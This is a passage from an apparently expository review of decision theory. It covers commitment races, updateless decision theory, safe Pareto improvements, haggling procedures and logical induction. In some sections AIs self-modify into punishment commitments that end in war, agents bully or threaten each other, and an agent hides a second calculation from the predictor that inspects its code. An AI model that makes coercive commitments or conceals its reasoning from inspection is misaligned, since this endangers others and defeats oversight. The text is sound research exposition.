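It also means that games between these programs, like repeated games, have many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone. With the twins' payoffs, one equilibrium has player 1's program always cooperate while player 2's cooperates 60% of the time. Player 1 then averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 2.4. Each program defects if the other player submits any other program, so player 1 would get at most 1 by switching. The reverse arrangement, in which player 1 averages 2.4, is also an equilibrium.

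If each player submits the program that favours them, neither program is paired with the one it requires, and both players get 1. Demski describes the change as turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player only if the other cooperates too. Although the programs can check each other's code, the players have to choose an equilibrium before writing them.

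## What happens when both agents try to commit first?

Two players who each insist on the equilibrium that favours them do even worse in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, because they crash and get 0. (A driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, the one who swerves alone gets 1, and two who swerve get 2 each.)

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents could reason their way into such a crash. It considers "consequentialists", agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much. If two of these agents meet, the first to bind itself can dictate terms to the other, so each has a reason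 to bind itself as soon as possible, which creates a commitment race.

### A race in logical time

In the usual story about Chicken, a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver can still see it. Clock time determines who committed first in that story, but logical time matters instead when agents can predict each other. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the other on its own subjective timeline and submitting to whatever commitments it has learned about so far.

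Suppose A must act today and B will act in a hundred years. If A works out that B will go straight, A does best to swerve, and B wins despite moving a century later. A rough model of B, or a little thought about the incentives in the game, may be enough for A to work this out, without a message from B or a full simulation of B. If B would have predicted an earlier commitment by A to go straight and swerved in response, A would have done better to commit before working out what B would do.

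An agent that has only just understood its situation therefore has a reason to stop thinking and commit. Kokotajlo adds that if others can observe an agent's thoughts, it can't think for longer and pretend that it hadn't. Going updateless is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to go updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

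### When committing looks best

Let *q* be the probability that the other driver yields if the agent commits to going straight. Committing is then worth 3*q*. Suppose that if the agent waits, the other driver commits, so the agent swerves and gets 1. The agent should then commit if *q* is above 1/3.

If two agents each put *q* at one half, each expects 1.5 from committing and 1 from waiting, so both commit and they crash. Each has maximised expected utility under its own prior, and one half isn't an absurd guess about an opponent it hasn't studied.

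This calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Waiting is worth only 1 if the other driver always uses the time to commit. If a driver who would yield to a commitment also swerves when the agent waits and swerves, waiting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, and the threshold rises to 1/2.
- A crash is only slightly worse than yielding. If it cost each driver 10, committing would be worth 3*q* − 10(1 − *q*), and *q* would have to be above 11/13, or about 85%. Two agents that are 90% confident would still crash.
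- The commitment is permanent and all-or-nothing, and the other driver can respond to it. If the other driver's act were already fixed, the agent could wait, find out what it was and respond. That would be worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, which is at least as good as committing for every *q*.
- The two agents choose independently. Exact copies that know they are copies get 0 if they commit and 2 if they swerve, so under UDT they swerve.

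The race is therefore a danger mainly to agents that differ, and that can influence each other by being predictable.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

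Two reasonable standards can clash. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of something, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of the maximum for each. If A uses the second standard and B the first, they demand 117 units between them, and each considers the other a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a foolish commitment, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. They would all gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. This argument is good if early commitments are easy to make and hard to undo, as they might be for a program that can rewrite itself. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

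### Separate veils of ignorance

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that UDT leads agents into this kind of race. An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to its policy. It loses nothing by deciding early if one of its options is to decide later. It would also like to know how the others will react. When two such agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before the other does, and Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

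The race also makes the decision harder. An agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations has to compare 1,024 policies instead of two acts. It has even more options to compare if it tries to get ahead of the other agent by choosing how to respond to each of the other's policies. But to commit first, it has to decide quickly, and in a way simple enough for the other agent to predict.

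Demski compares UDT with moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will be. An updateless agent does something similar with its own possible selves. In counterfactual mugging, the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails can cooperate because both use the prior the agent had before the toss.

Two separate agents have no such common starting point. People's expectations roughly agree because they have spent their lives learning about the same world, but an agent behind a veil has set that learning aside. It also can't check which veil the other agent is behind without coming out from behind its own.

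Even two fair-minded agents can fail in this way. Suppose one adopts the rule that the older driver goes straight, while the other adopts the rule that the heavier driver does. Neither knows yet whether it will be older or heavier, so neither rule is selfish. If age and weight are unrelated, both drivers go straight a quarter of the time and both swerve a quarter of the time. They average 1.5 each, but would have averaged 2 if they had shared either rule.

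Demski's argument shows that updateless agents won't necessarily share a prior. It doesn't show that their priors will usually clash, and agents built in similar ways might start from similar ones. But that would be a matter of luck, because UDT itself has no rule for choosing a prior.

### Does an updateless agent have reason to fear information?

In 2024 Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, described the race from an updateless agent's point of view. The agent realises that more thinking might teach it something that would make it yield, so it hurries to commit. Yudkowsky replied that this misunderstands updatelessness, because an updateless agent has decided how to act on each thing it might learn and so never needs to stay ignorant. The exception is when another agent punishes it simply for knowing something, and Yudkowsky thinks the punisher should lose by doing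 so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn safely and admitted that the frightened agent was something of a caricature. But the agent still has to decide which of its acts should depend on which information. An agent that responds to what the other driver does can avoid a crash but can be bullied, while one that ignores what the other driver does can't be bullied but may crash. The better policy depends on what the agent's opponents are like, which it has to judge from its prior.

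Yudkowsky is right that information does no harm to an agent with a settled policy. A driver who will go straight whatever happens can safely study the other driver. But the policy can still be a bad one. The two agents that put *q* at one half would still crash even if they learned everything about each other after committing.

Soto therefore shows that two agents can follow UDT perfectly and still end up with the worst outcome for both, but not how often this would happen. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way to coordinate, while Soto puts the chance that most of them will do so easily at under 50%. Soto points out that as a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not a copy of themselves. Likewise, agents that get better at finding agreements may also get better at exploiting them, though Soto grants that the first ability could grow faster.

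Some people defend a policy that discourages bullies without always ending in a crash. If the other driver commits to going straight, the agent swerves with a probability just under 2/3. The committed driver then averages slightly less than the 2 it would have got if both had swerved, so a driver who foresees this policy has no reason to commit. But a driver who committed early because it expected a different response will still go straight, and the two then crash a little over a third of the time. The agents must also agree on which outcome is fair, which is easy in a symmetrical game like Chicken but not when they are dividing the 100 units.

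A simpler idea is for an agent to avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) relied on this at first, but a later note on the post describes a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and makes only a smaller claim, that the proposed solution would stop a slight overlap between two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster.

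### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to reduce the damage when agents make incompatible demands. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for safe ones, which leave nobody worse off however the game would otherwise have gone.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a trusted commission. If both commissions send an army to claim it, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to claim it only by sending a leader without an army, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure, so they should make the same demands as before, but nobody dies if the demands clash. Each country's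 instruction must take effect only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to a version of Chicken with larger stakes. A coin toss to decide who dares would be worth 3 to each player. But a player who is confident of winning expects 5, so if both are confident, both refuse the toss. They may also pretend to be confident to get a better deal.

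The players can instead agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them at the same time, and act on the result by a rule they fixed beforehand. Player 2 also has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better, but conceding is useful here because player 1 can give player 2 some of the 8.

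| Slips (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

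Each payoff *v* in the ordinary game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the other player swerves with probability above 5/6. A player who is sure of winning gets 5 either way, so they lose nothing by agreeing. The players can therefore accept the agreement however much they disagree about who would have won.

The players must be able to make binding joint commitments and, in this case, to transfer utility. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. That is plausible if the players form their plans before they hear about the agreement, but an agent that expected the agreement from the start might prepare to bargain harder. The agreement also doesn't end the race to commit first, since two players who both dare still get −2 when they could have had 4.

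DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, first show that players with definite beliefs about each other can still clash when they submit programs that can read each other's code. For example, two assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. Each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on the other's favourite time unless it meets a program that never yields. Each therefore submits a program that never yields, because that is the best reply to the program it expects, and the two fail to agree on a time.

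The proposed remedy is a program that renegotiates. It first works out what the two players' default programs would do. If that outcome is wasteful and both renegotiating programs name the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each follows its default. For example, the assistants might both name the third meeting time whenever they clash, and would then get 1 each. A player loses nothing by submitting such a program, provided it is certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

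The players still have to name the same improvement, and they may disagree about which one. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If nobody punishes a player for lengthening its list in certain harmless ways, players lose nothing by using programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In Chicken this minimum is 1, the payoff for yielding, and the players may fail to agree on anything better.

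However, this guarantee makes committing more tempting. If a clash now brings 1 instead of 0, going straight is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, while swerving is worth at most 1 + *q*. An agent should therefore go straight even if it thinks the other driver will almost certainly do the same. Both then go straight and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by swerving. The theorem compares a program with a version of itself that renegotiates, so it doesn't show that players will make the same demands when they expect to renegotiate. The agreement with the paper slips avoids this problem because it also raises the payoffs for swerving.

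If one player expects punishment for renegotiating, or can't verify the other's code, the programs may fall back on their defaults and clash as before.

### Learning from imagined games

Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and UDT gives two updateless agents no way to tell which to expect. Demski notes that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve repeated play, real or imagined. A reasoner that will play a game only once could first consider simpler versions of it, including ones where both players have had less time to think, and treat the results as earlier rounds.

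This assumes that both agents imagine roughly the same earlier rounds. If each agent instead imagines a history in which drivers like itself usually win, both will go straight.

Even with a shared history, many outcomes would be possible. In repeated Chicken, the drivers could take turns swerving and average 2 each, or one could nearly always give way to the other. An agent might also go straight in the early rounds to teach its opponent to swerve. If both agents try this and neither is willing to swerve, they face the same commitment race in the imagined rounds.

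The proposal also gives up part of what made UDT distinctive, because an agent that learns from imagined rounds is updating on logical facts. Demski accepts this ("UDT can't dance with its eyes closed") but still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary observations. Demski also suggests that agents might learn which veil to stand behind. Veils that reflected the real possibilities would be more likely to match, though Demski leaves open whether this would help agents coordinate.

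### Starting high and backing down

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* sets out a procedure, based on an idea of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which agents begin with high demands and lower them as they learn. It is designed for infra-Bayesian agents, which judge a policy by the worst case that their hypotheses allow. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave, and each hypothesis promises it a certain payoff. The agent then repeats these steps:

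1. It discards the hypotheses that its experience has refuted.
2. From the rest, it picks out those that promise the most, and chooses one of them at random according to its prior.
3. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something refutes it.

Suppose two such agents play Chicken over and over. Each first tries the hypothesis that the other always swerves, so both go straight, crash, and discard that hypothesis. They then try hypotheses under which the other nearly always swerves, and crash again. The two agents can average at most 4 a round between them, so they keep lowering their demands until the total is 4 or less. If both back down at the same rate, they reach about 2 each. If one backs down a little more slowly, they might settle at 2.5 and 1.5.

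Agents with compatible demands still have to coordinate their actions. If they take turns, for example, they must agree on whose turn it is. The procedure relies on "password" hypotheses that the other players will settle into a certain pattern once the agent has played a certain sequence of acts. The agents try one password after another until they happen to finish at compatible moments, and then neither has a reason to change.

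These agents don't need to share a prior, as agents behind a veil of ignorance do, but the outcome depends on how their priors differ. The post conjectures that either two players will reach a nearly efficient outcome, or one will play the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff and the other will play its best response. In the second case, one driver in Chicken always swerves and gets 1 while the other gets 3, and both players in a prisoner's dilemma defect.

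Haggling also works only if the game goes on indefinitely and the agents can recover from their mistakes. It can't help two agents whose first crash is a war that destroys them both. An opponent that never forgives a defection can also trap an agent that was only testing a hypothesis. An agent that backs down more slowly tends to get more, so a designer who knows that the other side will haggle has a reason to build an agent that never backs down. If both designers do this, their agents will crash in every round.

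The post proves that an agent's long-run payoff will be at least what any true hypothesis on its list guarantees, but not that the agents will reach an efficient outcome. In a later review, Kosoy calls the argument for efficiency "pretty informal" and says that nobody has stated even a rigorous conjecture. With three players, the procedure can fail. In one of the post's examples, two players find a deal that meets their demands and stop bargaining, although another outcome would have helped someone without hurting anyone.

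## What would it mean not to update on logical facts?

An agent that learns from imagined games, as Demski suggests, does not update on what it observes but does update on what it works out by reasoning. A logically updateless agent would update on neither, and would choose its policy from a state of ignorance about mathematics as well as about observations.

### A coin made from pi

Nesov posed the standard test case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), which replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $1,000, provided that the agent would have handed over $100 on an even digit. (Nesov's prize is again $10,000.)

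An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives even and odd a probability of one half each, so being an agent that pays has an expected value of $450, as it did with the coin. But the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd. The agent therefore pays because of a prize it would have received only in a world that was never possible.

A commenter points out that Omega could have looked up the digit beforehand and picked an even one to be sure of the money. Nesov stipulates that Omega isn't trying to win and would have run the game whatever the digit was. Another safeguard is to draw the digit's position at random. If the draw had been 10,001, the digit would have been 5 and the agent would have won the prize, so the agent wins in a possible world. Nesov calls this a perfect analogy with the coin, but the random draw makes the problem easier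 because the agent can now pay for the sake of possible worlds. In the hard version, the position is fixed.

### What does Omega predict?

Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is odd. To decide about the prize, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if it found that the digit was even. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 post by Slepnev, argues that this question has no answer, because an agent that checked the digit would find that it is odd.

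Nesov's solution is for Omega to edit the agent's program. Suppose the program calls a routine that computes the digit, and refuses to pay if the result is even. Omega replaces the result with "even", runs the rest of the program, sees it refuse, and keeps the prize.

Dai asked whether Omega could also test what the agent would do if 1 were even. Dai thinks a program's code gives no objective answer to such questions, so the result depends on how Omega does the editing. An agent that knew Omega's methods would rewrite itself to suit them, and no decision procedure would suit every possible Omega. Nesov replied that the digit is an easier case because an agent's knowledge of it comes from one place, while the fact that 1 is odd is involved in nearly everything the agent computes.

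Omega might miss one of the agent's calculations of the digit. Suppose the agent computes the digit a second time, in code that Omega doesn't recognise. If the two results disagree, the agent knows that it is in Omega's edited run, where paying costs it nothing, so it pays. If both results are even, it refuses. This agent wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even, so its expected gain before the digit is known is $500, which is $50 more than an honest payer's. It gains this advantage by hiding a calculation from Omega, so the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski expects that an agent in the even branch would eventually discover that the digit is even. Editing a single routine doesn't produce such a branch, because the agent's second calculation still gives an odd digit.

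In another version of the problem, Omega never has to reason about arithmetic it knows to be false. Suppose nobody can compute the digit on Monday, but everybody can on Friday. On Monday, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay on Friday if the digit is even, and commits to paying the prize with that probability if the digit is odd. As of Monday, an agent that is certain to pay has an expected gain of $450. The problem makes sense because Omega knows no more about the digit than the agent does, but it is still unclear whether the agent should pay on Friday.

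### The case for paying

Slepnev's argument for paying starts with an AI that must write a program to face Omega later. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. All that matters about the program is whether it pays on an even digit, so the AI is deciding whether to take a bet that wins $1,000 on odd and loses $100 on even. It takes the bet and writes a program that pays even if the program can compute the digit as easily as 2 + 2. If the AI instead gains the computing power itself and then refuses to pay, it does what it would have written the program not to do.

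In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the calculation, the agent gives up some utility in even worlds to gain more in odd ones. Afterward, it gives odd worlds no weight. Before calculating, the agent therefore has a reason to restrict its later choices.

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging but is much less exotic. Alice gets a high or a low card, may show it, and would like to hide a high one. If she always shows a low card, staying silent reveals that her card is high. To prevent this, she must also stay silent when her card is low, which helps her only in the case where she was dealt a high one. An agent that calculates how strong its bargaining position is would face the same problem, with a logical fact in place of the card.

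### The case for treating logic differently

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) compares four reasons to act like an updateless agent and asks which of them also apply to logical facts.

Three reasons for paying Omega after a coin toss are harder to apply when Omega uses a logical fact instead of a coin. The first is that the agent cares about what happens in the tails world, but Stastny finds it "nonsensical" to care in this way about a world where the trillionth digit of pi is different. The second is that the agent could be inside Omega's simulation. Nobody can simulate an impossible world, although a simulator could sometimes fool an agent into believing in one. The third is that agents who pay win, but an agent that knows the prize was impossible can reasonably say that it wins by keeping the $100.

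The remaining reason is commitment, which Slepnev's argument relies on. An agent that commits before it knows a digit has a reason to keep that commitment later. But this reason applies only to facts the agent didn't know when it committed. An agent that has always known that 2 + 2 = 4 never had a reason to commit to a bargain that pays off if 2 + 2 = 5.

Nesov replies to Stastny by imagining a negotiation between three agents. One knows that a digit is odd, one "knows" that it is even, and one doesn't know. The second agent can't exist, so the first has no direct reason to consider its interests. But the third has to consider the second's interests, and the first has reason to consider the third's. On this account, the informed agent pays out of regard for the ignorant agent, without caring about impossible worlds. This is more plausible than caring about false arithmetic, but it persuades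 only an agent that already wants to honour its ignorant self's bargains.

A commenter on Slepnev's post points out a difference between coins and digits. A UDT agent normally has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and it learns from an observation only where in that collection it is. If it opens a box and finds nothing, for example, it learns that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty. But when it computes a digit, it learns something about the whole collection, since working calculators show the same digit in every world. This changes the value of each policy, and UDT has no rule for choosing between the values before and after the calculation. The commenter tentatively answers that the agent should not pay.

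But the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate. Another commenter imagines a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, it also has empirical uncertainty about what is in the safe, and solving the problem removes both kinds of uncertainty at once. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, even Demski, who would have agents be updateless only about observations, finds it "quite uncomfortable" to treat the two so differently.

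Wyeth (2025) makes a more practical objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. An agent that never revises its prior about mathematics may follow a stupid strategy forever because that prior was wrong. Wyeth would not build a robot that way, but concedes that a carefully constructed prior might help by making nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become smart.

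### What a definition must supply

Even people who want the agent to pay don't want it to ignore mathematics. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Slepnev asks for an agent that pays Omega but still computes the digit for a straight bet. Suppose someone offers the agent $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and takes $100 for a wrong answer. Guessing wins nothing on average, while computing the digit guarantees $100.

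To get both cases right, a definition of logical updatelessness has to supply:

- a starting state of ignorance
- a probability for each logical possibility
- a set of policies that the ignorant agent can evaluate
- a rule for which facts stay excluded when it chooses among them.

The starting state is hard to specify because an agent needs to think in order to have beliefs. Benson-Tilsen asks how an agent can "meta-think without doing any actual thinking". In ordinary probability theory, the maximum entropy prior includes the information the agent has been given and adds nothing. Nobody has found an equivalent for an agent that has done some calculations and not others. It is also easy to define the wrong kind of ignorance, as Garrabrant did in *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors*. The agent described there is updateless about which logical theory is true, but not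 about the results of computations, so it could be unsure about the axioms of set theory and still know the digit.

The probabilities can't follow the usual rules, because the axioms of arithmetic already settle every digit of pi. A 50% chance of an odd digit therefore means giving weight to a theory that contradicts itself, though the shortest proof of the contradiction may be very long. Slepnev, working with Paul Christiano and others at the workshop, tried three ways of assigning such weights:

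1. They built theories by adding one axiom at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This could get stuck, because sometimes both an axiom and its negation lead to a short contradiction.
2. They scored complete theories by how many consistency checks they passed, and said that A implies B if the best-scoring theory containing A also contains B. But Peano arithmetic then "implies" both that it is consistent and that it isn't, because both additions leave it free of contradictions and get a perfect score.
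3. They drew valid proofs at random, with probabilities that depended on the proofs' length. The probability of a payoff, given that the agent runs a certain program, is then the share of relevant proofs that end in that payoff.

The third method also works with inconsistent theories. The agent can average over one theory in which the digit is even and another in which it is odd, then choose a program to run. It chooses a program that pays Omega, but for the straight bet it chooses one that computes the digit first. Slepnev says that this works "given a suitable prior", so someone still has to pick the theories and their weights. In this example, they would have to know in advance which digit would matter.

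To evaluate policies, the ignorant agent has to know what each would lead to. For example, it must know that Omega's prediction depends on what the agent's own program does with an even digit. This is a logical fact too, and the agent has to think to discover it. It must think enough to see a reason to pay, but if it thinks too much, it may find out the digit. The agent needs what Benson-Tilsen calls a "thin" prior, which contains few logical facts but enough to judge policies and to learn from later calculations. No one has yet found such a prior.

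The rule for excluded facts can't simply name the digit. An agent that ignores the 10,000th digit but uses the sum of the first 10,000 digits and the sum of the first 9,999 has only to subtract one from the other. Excluding everything related to the digit goes too far the other way. Suppose that Omega asks for $1 on even and offers $2 on odd, and that a quick calculation gives a hint. Half the time, the hint raises the probability of odd to 75%, and otherwise it lowers it to 25%. Without the hint, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. A policy of paying only after a favourable hint is worth

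0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent should use the hint if Omega keeps the hint the same when asking what the agent would have done on the other parity. If Omega might change the hint too, the agent should choose its policy before looking at it. The facts the agent should exclude therefore depend on what the predictor holds fixed, and an agent that has just started thinking is unlikely to know that.

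### Handing over to a cleverer self

Garrabrant traces these difficulties to a single cause in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the simple models where updatelessness has a clear definition, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only about the world, so it is as clever at the start as it will ever be. It writes a table that assigns an act to each observation, and its later selves only have to look up their acts.

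An agent that learns logic becomes cleverer over time. Its first self can't write out a table of actions in advance, because covering every combination of a hundred yes-or-no results would take about 10³⁰ rows. It has to choose a program instead, which hands control to a more powerful agent whose reasoning it can't follow. An empirically updateless agent, by contrast, hands control to a simple policy that it understands. Garrabrant compares the logical case to other problems in which a limited agent must direct a more powerful one, such as a person directing an AI.

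The first self can easily check a one-line program such as "Pay whenever Omega asks, whatever the digit." But the agent needs a program that uses its calculations where they help and ignores them where a bargain depends on ignoring them, including in bargains the first self has never thought of. The first self can't test such a program case by case, so it has to trust the program to tell these cases apart.

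Demski and colleagues have proved two results about this kind of trust. The first concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. If an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, a policy that includes rewriting itself does no better than one that behaves the same way without rewriting, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all of the agent's behavior, and no self has to trust another. A realistic result would need to cover an earlier self that can't predict what the later one will do.

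UDT 1.0 comes closer, because it chooses each response separately and can be uncertain about the others. Demski and colleagues show that it has no reason to modify itself either, but only by assuming that it never fails to coordinate with itself. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

An agent can also be logically updateless in an easy way, much like policy selection. It forms its beliefs once and uses them to choose the next program to run, which chooses the one after that, and so on. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "small" prior and says that it is probably stable in a somewhat trivial sense. We would know only that the later agent does whatever looked best at one early moment.

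### Learning or committing

In ordinary decision problems, free information never makes an agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. Knowing the digit is worth $100 in the straight bet. But with Omega, an agent that acts on the digit refuses to pay when the digit is even, so it never gets the prize and misses out on the $450 that an agent that pays could expect.

Suppose an agent will face the straight bet with probability *b* and Omega otherwise, and must either act on the digit in both cases or ignore it in both. Acting on it is worth $100 × *b*, and ignoring it is worth $450 × (1 − *b*). The agent should act on it only if *b* is above 9/11, or about 82%. An agent that foresaw both problems could choose a separate response to each and get the full value of both. But an agent can't list every use it will ever have for every mathematical fact, so it has to give up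 some of the benefits of learning or some of the benefits of commitment.

The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Suppose it computes the digit, finds that it is even, and considers whether to use this fact when Omega asks for $100. If its answer depends on the digit, it will use the fact and refuse to pay. Omega predicts this, so the agent wouldn't have got the prize if the digit had been odd. If its answer doesn't depend on the digit, it pays, but it is following a rule that it could have chosen before the calculation, and it still needs a prior to choose that rule.

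Forgetting looks more promising. Suppose an agent expects to use the trillionth digit of pi only on a quiz show, where the host might ask whether it is even. The agent could commit to computing the digit if asked, answering, and then erasing the digit and every record of its answer. It would win the quiz and still not know the digit when it met Omega.

Forgetting the digit doesn't help the agent with Omega, because Omega begins by announcing it. Even if Omega kept quiet, the agent could compute the digit again. The agent pays only if it has a policy of paying regardless of the digit, and with that policy it has no need to forget anything. An agent that expects to need this commitment only for this bargain can resolve to pay Omega and still use the digit everywhere else.

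Both plans require the agent to know, before it does the calculation, either every situation where the fact will be useful or every situation where acting on it will leave the agent worse off. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT in general has the same limit, because it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A quiz contestant can do this for one digit of pi. An agent that is still learning mathematics doesn't yet know which facts it will discover, let alone who will offer it a bargain that depends on them.

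## Can a bounded reasoner be updateless about logic?

An agent that is still learning mathematics has to make decisions that depend on statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the best available theory of how it should assign probabilities to them. Most later attempts to define a logically updateless agent have started from logical induction.

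### Prices on sentences

The theory treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents on day *n* means the agent gives the sentence a probability of 70% that day. The agent has to buy and sell at the prices it lists.

Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders then place orders based on all the prices so far, including that day's. Each trader is a program that must compute its trading strategy within a time limit that grows as a fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, notes that this particular limit isn't crucial.

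A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader has spent $5, the most it ever risks, on shares that are worth $10. It gains another 50 cents every day after that.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but can never settle which. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and they are certain to be worth at least $10. So the formal definition uses the value of a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the proved sentences haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without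 limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for any theorem prover and gave an algorithm for computing it. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of the possible ones to a single combined trader, giving less money to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

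It can always find such prices because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. Consider the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always win. But if the trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither.

### What the prices guarantee, and when

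In the long run, every price settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and they obey the laws of probability for the sentences the axioms leave open.

Logical inductors also learn to assign reasonable probabilities to statements before the prover settles them. If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof takes far longer to find. If traders can find no pattern in remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits. The price of "this digit is even" should likewise approach 50 cents, which is the belief an agent needs to pay Omega over a digit it hasn't computed. Levine suggests that in games between programs,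 an agent could use a logical inductor to assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" before it has a proof either way.

But the theory guarantees nothing about any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. There is also no computable limit on how long a theorem's price might take to get close to $1 and stay there. With such a limit, a computer could test whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

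The theory also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about what would follow from a false statement. In 1993, mathematicians could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. An inductor at a similar stage might do so too, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no proof that it would. This matters for decisions because an agent has to consider what would follow from acts it won't take.

### Bets on acts that never happen

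*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem. On day *n*, the agent uses that day's prices to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each act, then takes the act with the higher expected payoff. It should learn to take the $10, but with some logical inductors it takes the $5 every time.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it on two conditional bets. A conditional bet is refunded if its condition isn't met. The trader bets that the payoff will be 5 if the agent takes the $5, and that it will be 0 if the agent takes the $10.

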